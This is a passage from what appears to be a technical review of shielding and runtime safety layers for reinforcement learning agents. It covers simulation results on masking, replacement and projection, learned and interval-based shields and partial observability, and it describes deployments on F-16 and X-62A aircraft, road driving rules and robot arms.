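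The shield used estimates of how ghosts and forklifts move, so these tests don't quite fit the exact-model case either. Jansen and colleagues also relaxed the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress and tightened it again afterwards, a procedure the convergence proof does not cover.

### How much risk to allow

More recent demonstrations use stronger learning algorithms and separate the effect of a zero-risk shield from that of one that allows some risk. In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone in two grid worlds with a version of proximal policy optimisation that accepts a list of permitted actions.

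The first grid contains a second drone, which the shield assumes is trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually achieved a similar reward. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the shielded agent learned faster because the shield handles the hardest part of the task, avoiding the second drone, so the agent only has to learn the route.

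In the second grid, wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. The shields limit the probability of a crash within the next 20 steps to 0, 3% or 5%. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest route, which runs through a narrow gap between buildings. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a limit of 0, it flew around the buildings and earned a lower reward than with the other limits.

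The two tolerant shields led to faster learning and a higher reward than either the zero-risk shield or no shield at all. They removed the most dangerous routes from the search while leaving a good one open. Stricter limits reduced crashes during training, so the designer still has to trade safety against reward. But the result comes from a single map. Without the gap between the buildings, the zero-risk shield might have slowed learning and lowered reward only slightly or not at all.

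### Masking, replacing and projecting

Designers must also decide how the shield corrects the agent. Masking works like a pre-shield. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, and projection swaps it for the closest safe one. In a 2023 version of their survey, Krasowski and colleagues compared the three on two stabilization tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and holding a drone at a fixed point in a vertical plane while random disturbances push it.

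For each task, the experiments used the same calculated set of safe states for all three methods, so the methods differ only in how they correct the agent. Each method was trained with five algorithm variants (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions), and every training run was repeated with ten random seeds.

Agents using masking, replacement or projection never left the safe set. Agents without a shield violated the limits on both tasks, even after their learning had converged. On the drone task, replacement with a random safe action earned the highest average reward. It also changed the agent's action in a smaller share of steps than projection did. Krasowski and colleagues report a higher intervention figure for masking than for replacement, but that figure measures how large the set of safe actions is compared with its size when the drone is at rest.

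Random replacement looks like the crudest of the three methods, so its success is surprising. Krasowski and colleagues give two reasons why projection did worse:

- Projection usually puts the action on the border of the safe set. If the drone keeps asking for more thrust to the left, it gets as much as is still safe, and at the next step fewer actions are safe than before. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave it with almost no choice.
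- Small rounding errors can leave the optimisation problem without a solution. The shield then needs another fallback, such as an earlier solution or a backup controller.

Masking is easy when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. For continuous actions, no efficient general method exists unless the safe set is roughly a box, with separate upper and lower limits for each component of the action. The pendulum's action has only one component, so a safe range is enough, and masking did well on that task. The drone's action has two components, and masking had mixed results.

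The task itself may also favour random replacement. An agent trying to stay near a fixed point in the middle of the safe set can recover quickly from one odd action, but a delivery drone that takes a random safe turn may lose much more time. Krasowski and colleagues leave open how much the choice of substitute action matters on harder tasks, and mention a 2023 study of energy systems by Ceusters and others in which a backup controller did better than random safe actions.

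The reward signal also had a large effect. Performance was best when the agent received a constant penalty each time the shield changed its action. With this penalty, both replacement and projection earned more reward than the average unshielded agent, and the shield intervened least. Crediting the agent with the substitute action helped projection but harmed replacement, because a random substitute is often an action the policy would almost never have chosen.

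This seems to contradict the 2017 grid world result, where penalties led to worse paths, but the difference between the tasks probably explains it. Staying away from the border of the safe set also keeps a drone close to its target, so the penalty and the reward favor the same behavior. In the grid, the best path ran close to danger, and the penalty pushed the robot off that path. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other environments may need more careful tuning and that the penalty could fail altogether.

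### What the policy itself learns

An agent can do well behind a shield without having learned to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the agent doesn't need to learn what the shield already enforces, and its reward function can be simpler. But it also means that the violation counts above measure the shield and the policy together. Measuring the policy alone would require training it behind a shield, then counting violations with the shield off. The results reported here come from agents whose shield was still on.

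That number is likely to be high, since a policy trained behind a shield has little or no experience of what the blocked actions do. The warehouse results support this. Success rose steadily with the number of shielded crossings, which suggests that forklifts did not learn at those crossings how to behave at the others. Jansen and colleagues likewise attribute much of the higher Pac-Man score to the shield rescuing the agent.

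The intervention rate is a rough substitute for testing the policy without its shield. If a shield still changes 2% of actions at the end of training and an episode has 200 steps, the policy proposes an average of four blocked actions per episode. Not all of them would cause an accident, because a shield also blocks actions that only might. But without the shield, the first one may take the agent to states it has never seen, where it is likely to make further mistakes. A rate close to zero is therefore encouraging but does not prove that the policy is safe by itself.

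Removing a shield because the agent has stopped having accidents would be risky. The 2025 review suggests relaxing the limit on risk as the agent becomes more proficient, to allow more exploration. If proficiency means high reward and few violations, the shield may be responsible for both, so an operator should first check how often it still intervenes. Proving where the policy is safe is more reliable. Corsi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to verify the neural network itself and activate the shield only in the regions where verification finds unsafe behaviour.

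A second problem is that shielded agents may operate close to the permitted limit. If the shortest route runs along the edge of the safe set, a reward-seeking agent has an incentive to take it, since the shield will stop it from leaving the set. This is harmless while the model is exact, but if the model is slightly wrong, the agent spends most of its time near the edge, where the error matters most.

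Several measures can counteract this:

- The designer can penalise interventions, which lowered their frequency in the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues.
- Projection can aim for a point some distance inside the safe set instead of its border. Krasowski and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn the size of this margin.
- The substitute can be the action that leads furthest away from danger. Fisac and colleagues argued in 2019 that this performs better than projection in uncertain real environments.

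The second and third measures sacrifice some reward for a larger margin for error. A penalty does the same if the best route passes close to danger, as in the 2017 grid. None of these measures removes the need for a shield, because they only make unsafe proposals rarer or less serious.

### Testing a shield against its own model

In most of these experiments, the same researchers wrote both the simulator and the shield's model. Alshiekh and colleagues call their models of the two grid worlds precise. In Seaquest, the agent worked from the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator, so it could not misread them. Krasowski and colleagues drew the disturbances for their drone from the same range they had used to calculate the safe states.

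Zero violations under these conditions confirm the theorem and the software but do not test the model. For example, a million missions without a crash in a simulator where gusts never exceed 10 m/s provide no evidence about gusts of 12 m/s.

Checking the software is still worthwhile because a proof about real numbers doesn't cover a computer's rounding errors. Krasowski and colleagues note that small numerical errors in projection can lead to unsafe actions. The experiments also provide information that the proofs don't, such as how fast agents learn and how much reward they give up.

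Krasowski and colleagues are fairly optimistic that their results will transfer to real systems. Engineers often describe a complicated machine with a simple model and add a disturbance term for everything the model leaves out, so shielding a real drone might be a problem much like the simulated one. Software can then check whether the model allows every motion recorded on the real machine. This test can expose a bad model, but it covers only conditions that occurred during recording, and rare events are the most likely to be missing. The results comparing methods therefore seem more likely to transfer than the absence of violations.

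### Why practitioners rarely use shields

Despite these results, shields have seen little use in reinforcement learning. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame two practical obstacles. First, the only tool they know of that computes shields for probabilistic environments is their own program, Tempest, which runs from the command line, whereas most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python. Users had to write their own code to connect Tempest's table of results to their programs. Second, somebody has to describe the environment in a specialised language called PRISM, keeping everything relevant to safety and leaving out the rest, and few practitioners have learned to do this.

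Their Python library Tempestpy addresses the first obstacle. The user supplies a model, a rule and a limit on risk. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and wraps the simulator so that the agent can choose only permitted actions. If no action is within the limit, the agent may choose among the least risky ones. It also supports post-shields, for which the user selects the substitute action.

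Pranger and Könighofer built Minigrid Safe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. It generates the PRISM model automatically from the simulator, so the user doesn't have to write or read it.

They trained agents on two of these grids and averaged the results over five runs. In the first, the agent walks past lava on tiles where it slips with probability 0.1. With a shield whose risk limit was 1% or 0.1%, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. In the second grid, an opponent patrols a fixed route, and the shield assumes the worst about the opponent's movements. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the opponent, and its reward remained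 low.

The automatic translation prevents modelling mistakes, so Minigrid Safe is useful for learning how shields work but cannot show how a shield performs when its model is wrong. For other environments, users have to write the model and a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states. Tempest lists every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace the list with a more compact symbolic representation and to add automatic translations for other simulators, including one for robotics.

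## Experiments where the model is learned or the state is hidden

The automatic translation in Minigrid Safe works because the simulator already contains the rules of its grid worlds. For most environments nobody has such rules, so several research groups have tried to learn the shield's model from the agent's experience. The shield should keep the agent from taking unsafe actions, but the data that show which actions are unsafe come from taking them. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) accept that nobody can rule out violations during exploration without knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics.

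A shield that blocks every unfamiliar action also keeps the agent from collecting the data needed to loosen the shield. Brorholt and colleagues point out that such a shield treats an action that has often failed the same as one the agent has hardly tried. A designer therefore has to supply some knowledge in advance, accept some accidents, or do both.

### An automaton learned during training

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without any model. Their program records each training run as a sequence of the agent's actions, the environment's moves and the resulting labels, and stores all runs in a tree. Runs that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. The program then turns the tree into a finite-state machine by merging points whose recorded continuations agree. It computes a shield from this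 machine in the usual way.

Suppose a robot reaches the same corner by two routes, and on one of them it goes north from the corner and hits a wall. If the program merges the two visits into one state, the shield also blocks north on the other route, where the robot has never tried it.

Waga and colleagues had to change two parts of the standard procedure so that the shield would not block too much:

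- The standard algorithm merges two points unless the data contradict this. Early in training there are few data to contradict anything, so it merges points that differ. The new version merges only points that share a recorded continuation of a minimum length, and this length is greatest while the agent's episodes are still short.
- A classical shield blocks an action if the model contains no outcome for it. The new version treats unknown outcomes as safe, so the agent can try the action.

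Because of the second change, the agent usually has to make a mistake at least once before the shield can prevent that mistake or similar ones.

Waga and colleagues prove that the agent is safe once the learned machine covers everything the real system can do. They argue that training reaches this point "in the limit" if the agent eventually tries every available action and its episodes are long enough to visit every state. There is no guarantee that this happens within any particular number of episodes. The result also requires that the agent's and environment's moves together determine what the system does next.

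A 2022 study tested the method on seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs for each, and compared it with ordinary learning and with safe padding, an earlier method that learns an MDP and keeps the agent away from the neighbourhood of danger. The new shield had the fewest bad training episodes on all seven tasks, but the size of the gain varied. On a small grid with a second robot that moves at random, the average number of episodes with a collision fell by about a fifth, from 6,996 to 5,623. In a car racing game, episodes in which the car left the road and kept spinning fell by about 77% compared with ordinary learning and about 70% compared with safe padding. The racing course was the same in every episode, which probably made old mistakes more useful for predicting new ones.

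Waga and colleagues attribute safe padding's weaker results to its lack of generalisation. It treats every observation as a separate state, so it learns little about similar places from a crash in one place. It also often classifies no action as safe, and the agent then explores as if it had no shield. However, the new method's merging lengthened training runs by as much as two and a half hours.

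Tappler and colleagues removed the assumption of determinism in the same year. Their program merges two points if a statistical test finds no difference between their continuations, producing an MDP with estimated probabilities. The first shield permits every action, and each later one is built from all the runs so far. In grid worlds with slippery floors, the later shields prevented many violations.

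### Learned features of safe and unsafe actions

A tree of runs helps little if states and actions are continuous, because the agent almost never visits exactly the same point twice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a neural network to estimate how similar two situations are. Its method, ADVICE, first lets the agent explore without a shield and records each state and action. It labels a state-action pair unsafe if the episode ended in failure immediately afterwards, and safe if the next state completed at least part of the task or the pair was the first of its episode. The network doesn't train on the remaining pairs.

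The network turns each pair x into a short list of numbers, h(x). Its training compares two pairs x₁ and x₂ at a time and minimises

‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖² if both are safe or both are unsafe, and
max(0, m − ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖²) if one is safe and the other is unsafe.

This moves pairs of the same kind together and pushes pairs of different kinds apart until their squared distance is at least m. Training also aims to reconstruct the original pair from h(x), so that h(x) retains the important features of the situation.

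The finished shield looks up the nearest recorded neighbours of each proposed action and permits the action if enough of them are safe. For example, with ten neighbours and a threshold of eight, it would block an action with only seven safe neighbours. The threshold changes during training with how often the agent has recently failed. After blocking an action, the shield tests a grid of alternatives and executes the safe one with the highest expected reward. If no alternative passes the test, it executes the agent's original choice. A classical shield with a correct model never has to make this exception.

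Bethell and colleagues report about 50% fewer violations than other methods, with a competitive reward. The comparison included a constrained optimisation method, a shield that stores past mistakes in a table, and a learned safety critic. They measured this reduction in particular simulators, so it doesn't bound the number of violations in a new environment.

ADVICE also starts protecting the agent late, after 500 to 1,000 unshielded episodes, though an earlier shield by Tappler and colleagues needed about 10,000. If half of ADVICE's unshielded episodes ended in failure, the agent would have had 250 to 500 accidents before shielding began. The labels may delay protection further, because they mark only the last action before a failure as unsafe, even if the decisive mistake came much earlier.

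### Intervals instead of estimates

Another approach estimates the probability of each outcome and calculates how far off the estimate could be. Suppose an action either causes a crash or is harmless, and the shield may permit it only if the risk of a crash is at most 10%. Suppose also that the true risk is 5% and that exactly 5% of the test runs end in a crash. The following table uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with 95% confidence.

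| Test runs | Crashes | Interval for the risk | Robust shield | Optimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1% to 24.9% | blocks | allows |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | blocks | allows |
| 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 9.0% | allows | allows |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | allows | allows |

A robust shield uses the upper end of the interval, so it is strict at first and becomes more permissive as data accumulate. An optimistic shield uses the lower end, which encourages exploration but gives little protection early on. A shield could also ignore the interval and use the observed rate of 5%. This would give the right decision in this example, but if the true risk were 15%, there would be a 40% chance of seeing at most two crashes in 20 test runs, and the shield would then permit an action whose risk exceeds the limit.

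More data bring the upper end closer to the true risk but never down to zero. After n test runs without a crash, it is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/n),

where τ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true value. With τ = 5%, the risk could still be as high as 1.8% after 200 runs without a crash, and 0.04% after 10,000. Data alone therefore cannot support the word "never". For that, the designer has to know from another source that a certain outcome is impossible.

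A model also contains many probabilities, and all their intervals must be right at the same time. If there are 10,000 of them and the overall confidence should be 95%, each interval can have only a 0.0005% chance of missing the true value. The upper end of the interval for the crash probability after 200 runs without a crash then rises from 1.8% to 6.2%.

*Robust Shielding* builds a shield from such intervals. It gives the agent a risk allowance, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did for exact probabilities, and assumes the worst values within each interval. The paper proves that, with confidence 1 − δ, every policy that complies with the shield has a risk of at most p in the real environment, during and after training. Here δ is the accepted probability that at least one interval is wrong.

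The guarantee thus contains two probabilities. With δ = 5% and p = 1%, one run in 100 may fail even if all the intervals are right. There is also a chance of up to 5% that some interval is wrong, in which case the theorem gives no limit on the risk. Running the agent more often doesn't reduce that 5% chance, because every run uses the same shield. The samples must also come from the MDP in which the agent will act, so test flights in calm weather are little help in estimating the risk in a storm.

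The paper's experiments used two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With a small or moderate number of samples, the shield based on observed rates often broke the safety limit, although its rewards were often high. The robust shields stayed within the limit throughout, and their rewards approached those of a shield with the exact model as the number of samples increased. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest sample sizes left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each measurement covers only 15 episodes from each of three training runs, so the theorem is stronger evidence for safety than the measured rates.

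The data came from a simulator, where the researchers could try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The guarantee therefore covers the agent's training but not the data collection. For 1,000 states with four actions each, 20,000 samples per state-action pair add up to 80 million, which few people could collect on a physical machine.

### Updating the intervals as the agent learns

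Brorholt and colleagues collect the data during training. The designer must say which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. After every 1,000 episodes, the program narrows its probability intervals and computes a new shield, which permits an action if the agent can then keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those almost as safe as the safest one. At first, usually no action qualifies, because every action looks dangerous while the intervals are wide.

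The agent takes a random action in 5% of steps, and the shield doesn't check these actions because doing so could keep the shield from improving. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random actions to those the shield permitted, the agent usually stopped exploring after it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better ones. But the unchecked actions remove any strict limit on the risk during training. One of the paper's estimators produces intervals with a guaranteed confidence level. The default estimator needs less data, but its intervals become correct only as the number of observations grows without bound.

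Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In most of the five environments, the agent had about as many violations during training as one whose shield used the exact probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, even though their reward included a penalty for violations.

Two environments show how much the result depends on the shield's lookahead. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip. In the gravity environment, it earns rewards by passing close to a gravity well that may pull it in. The table gives the final policy's reward and risk per episode.

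| Lookahead | Crossroads: reward and risk | Gravity: reward and risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% |
| 50 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 19.36, 13.2% |
| 100 steps | 5.12, 0.0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12, 0.0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

In the gravity environment, a shield with the exact probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 at a risk of 4.5%. The adaptive shield with a 100-step lookahead had a similar risk but less than half the reward, so most of the lost reward seems to come from not having the exact probabilities rather than from the safety limit.

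In an aircraft simulation, the final policy had a risk of 8.3%, above the 5% limit. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so the shield mostly fell back on the actions that looked safest. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and its intervals there were narrow because it flew there often. The shield then kept it on this route, even though untried routes may have been safer. A robust shield can therefore increase risk if it favors familiar routes over safer ones that the agent has rarely tried.

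### When the state is hidden

Even a correct model is not enough if the sensors don't reveal the current state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) solve this by tracking the set of all states the agent might be in. After each action, their program collects every state the action could have led to from any state in the set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. They use the result that whether the agent can stay safe with certainty depends only on which states are in the set, not on how likely each one is, so the designer doesn't need to know any probabilities.

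The shield permits an action only if every set of possible states that could result is safe. A set is safe only if at least one action is safe in all of its states. Suppose a drone that cannot hover must fly north or east and is in one of two cells. One cell has a building to the north, and the other has one to the east. The drone could avoid the building if its position were certain, but neither action is safe in both cells. The shield therefore has to keep the drone's position from ever becoming this uncertain.

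As with the earlier shields, the model must include every possible transition. If the shield should also keep the goal reachable, the model must contain only those transitions. An agent that keeps trying all permitted actions will then eventually reach the goal, but there is no bound on the number of steps.

Tracking sets of states can require a lot of computation, because 37 states have more than 130 billion subsets and the time needed to decide whether a safe policy exists can grow exponentially. On six grid tasks, however, a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, computed the shields in 2 seconds for the smallest task (37 states) and 167 seconds for the largest (5,976 states).

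The shielded agents never broke the rule and usually learned faster. In one maze with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. The shield made little difference in a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot. It rarely intervened, and a randomly moving agent reached the exit in only 8% of episodes with the shield, compared with about 1% without it.

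Carr and colleagues also tested how much of the shielded agents' advantage comes from the information in the shield's model. They gave unshielded agents the set of possible states as an additional input. With this input, the agents learned faster but still violated the rule. In the maze, one unshielded agent received its observations, the set of possible states and the list of actions the shield would permit. It still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observations.

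This is probably because an agent has to learn by trial and error what the extra inputs mean. In one run in the maze, an unshielded agent estimated the value of going south at 784 and west at 733. Going south was beneficial from some of the positions it might have been in but led towards a trap from others. The agent went south twice and hit the trap, losing 1,000 points. The shield would have blocked this regardless of the agent's estimates.

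### Safety during learning and after it

Carr and colleagues also measured how an agent behaves after its shield is removed, a question the experiments with a known model left open. They trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or gradually lowered the probability of applying it. The violation counts below are averages over the six tasks for REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, in runs of 5,000 episodes.

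| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| With a shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden change, the agents still had about half as many violations as agents that had never had a shield, probably because they had already found good routes to the goal. But they had no experience of the actions the shield had blocked. The gradual change let agents try a few of these actions and receive the penalty while the shield still prevented most accidents. A small number of accidents was apparently enough to teach the policy what to avoid, although a few violations remained.

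Fewer accidents in training don't always lead to a safer policy. Waga and colleagues tested their best controllers for 30 episodes each. In a taxi simulation, the share of safe episodes rose from 57% with ordinary learning to 100% with the learned shield. On the grid with the second robot, the share fell from 80% to 73%, although there had been fewer collisions during training. The shield had probably generalised too broadly and blocked moves the agent could have learned from.

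A learned shield is weakest in the first episodes, when the untrained policy is most dangerous. By the end of training, when the shield is strongest, the policy may need it least, so a learned shield seems better suited to an agent already trained in a simulator than to one starting from scratch in the real world. Of these methods, only the one by Carr and colleagues rules out violations from the first episode, and it requires someone to list every possible transition beforehand.

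## Trials and use on physical systems

Much of the list of possible transitions for aircraft, cars and robot arms comes from physics. Engineers know how sharply an F-16 can pull up and how long a robot arm takes to stop. Enforcement layers have therefore moved from simulators to real machines, though they have often been applied to human pilots, or to learned agents with a human ready to take the controls.

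### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness or don't know which way is up. Between 1992 and 2004, 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s caused 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk. In autumn 2014, the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an enforcement layer in which the pilot is the untrusted controller.

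The trigger rule needs only a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If the software predicts an imminent collision, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. MobyGeek's *Pilots Passed Out Mid-Flight, AI Software Got The Aircraft Back Up Automatically* reports a pull-up of 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The recovery starts at the last instant that still avoids the ground, so a pilot may dive steeply as long as the pull-up would still work. Simplex uses the same logic, and the pull-up here is the backup controller.

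In one recovery described by Fighter Sweep, a student pilot lost control at about 17,000 feet, and his instructor called for him to pull up as he passed 12,320 feet. Two seconds later he was at 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive. Just under two seconds after that, Auto-GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, with the aircraft losing more than 1,000 feet per second. Jackman (2016) reports in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* that this was considered the fourth confirmed save.

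The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, don't impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test*, explain why avoiding nuisance warnings ranks above recovering the aircraft. A classical shield puts safety before minimal interference. With an exact model, the order hardly matters because the layer can compute which dives end in a crash. With an imperfect terrain map, designers who choose the Auto GCAS order accept that the software will fail to prevent some crashes.

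A collision avoidance system can protect pilots only if they trust it enough to leave it switched on. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, a recovery manoeuvre similar to what they would fly themselves, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

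The published counts of saves have grown over time. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. AFRL gives no number of false activations, so outsiders cannot work out how often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

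Counting a save requires judging whether the aircraft would have crashed without the intervention. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive almost certainly would have crashed, but a distracted pilot might have pulled up a second later. The old crash rate offers a rough check. The 34 crashes come to about 2.6 a year, and the AFRL page dates from 2019 or later, so its 11 saves came no faster than crashes used to. This is consistent with most of the saves having prevented a crash. A better test would compare crashes per flight hour before and after 2014.

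The count also covers only one kind of accident. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Even if both figures are right, about a quarter of fatalities would remain, and those with other causes don't count as failures of the layer. Preventing mid-air collisions, for instance, is the task of a separate system, which the U.S. Air Force has been working to combine with Auto GCAS.

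### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. AI agents piloted it in 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022 (AFRL, *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet*, 2023). Some of the agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. By September 2023, that programme had made 21 test flights and flown the first dogfights in real aircraft between an AI-controlled jet and one flown by a human. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

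The main limits outside the learned policy came from a system of "safety trips" that, according to The Air Current, was proven in the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The test team left the trips unchanged for the AI flights. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said the flights were therefore no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though the agents were "completely unproven robots".

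The programme added further rules, partly in training and partly in software around the agents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the first simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before live flights. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the software connecting the agents to the aircraft, also implemented training rules and safety protocols.

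None of this is a formal proof about the agents. In a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the Defense Department said that the team trained and tested agents for compliance "in advance of formal verification methods". That year, the commandant of the Test Pilot School told Breaking Defense and other reporters that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Shield AI, which supplied one of the agents, hopes to avoid part of this problem. It told The Aviationist that its design allows the aircraft to be certified separately from the AI pilot.

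Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager said that crews never had to take control in the earlier flights either. Neither statement gives the number of times the automatic trips disengaged an agent, which would be more useful for judging the layer.

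The sample is also small. With no takeovers in 21 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true takeover rate extends up to 16% per flight. This interval assumes that all flights tested the same system, but the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the trials.

In autumn 2025, at least five agents flew about six more flights in a project called Have Remy, in which they had to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that the crew took over once an agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety parameters. It doesn't report how often each of these happened. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float in their seats. A layer that enforces flight limits doesn't prevent surprising maneuvers that stay within those limits. The project also tested software that monitors how closely an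 agent's real flying matches its simulated performance, according to The Aviationist (2026). The software resembles Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, but it checks the agent instead of the physics.

The flights continued in 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights against a live target, using a real sensor. In April, the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the test but gives no results for the rules.

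### A barrier function in flight

The same aircraft has also carried a layer with a mathematical proof, but with a human as the untrusted controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state, a level turn of 180 degrees. The smallest safety margin along this simulated path is h, provided that the turn also ends in a safe state. The software then blends two commands:

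executed command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

The constant β sets how early the backup gains influence. The backup makes up 5% of the command when βh is 3 and 90% when βh is 0.1. At the edge of the safe set it has full control, so the pilot feels a gradual loss of authority instead of a sudden takeover.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700. The aircraft stayed within the band, but it bobbed near the limits as control shifted back and forth. A more aggressive blend would have reduced the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

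In the g-force tests, the measured load went outside the 0.2 to 4 g limit by fractions of a g, although the software never commanded a load outside that range. In the model, the aircraft approaches a commanded load smoothly and never overshoots it, so capping the command is enough to prove that the load stays within the limit, but the real actuators are more complicated.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes and describe the overshoots as minor violations. That is fair in practice, since the pilot had asked for far more. But the aircraft broke the formal rule, "never above 4 g", even though the software did exactly what the proof required. The guarantee holds only where the model matches the aircraft, and the measured overshoots show this limit. A margin on the command or a better actuator model would fix the problem.

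In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a model of the X-62A under a barrier-function layer. It stayed within its limits after some tuning, but was tested only in simulation.

### Following distance on the road

On the road, the best-known rule set of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rule for following another car assumes that the car in front may brake hard at any time. The car behind may keep accelerating during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a moderate rate. The smallest safe gap is

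d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's highest acceleration, b_min is the braking it is sure to apply, and b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and another 55.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car can stop in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres. If the designer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s², the required gap falls to 15.4 metres. The result therefore depends heavily on how hard the designer assumes other drivers will brake. A large gap also encourages other drivers to cut in, after which the car has to fall back again.

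RSS is meant to guarantee that a car following its rules will not cause an accident, but the car can still be in one. For example, a crash in which another driver hits it from behind does not violate the guarantee.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes how a learned planner fits in. A learned policy chooses the car's goals, such as which lane to take and whom to let pass, and a planner that is not learned turns them into a path under hard constraints. Both papers are mainly theoretical and don't report how often the rules override a learned planner on public roads, so they support the design but not a claim about its safety record.

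### A robot arm near people

A shield for a robot arm can stop the arm as a fallback. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) presents a shield that checks the learned agent's current action at high frequency while the arm moves. If the action is unsafe, a failsafe planner replaces it. The shield guarantees that the arm stops before it could collide with a person.

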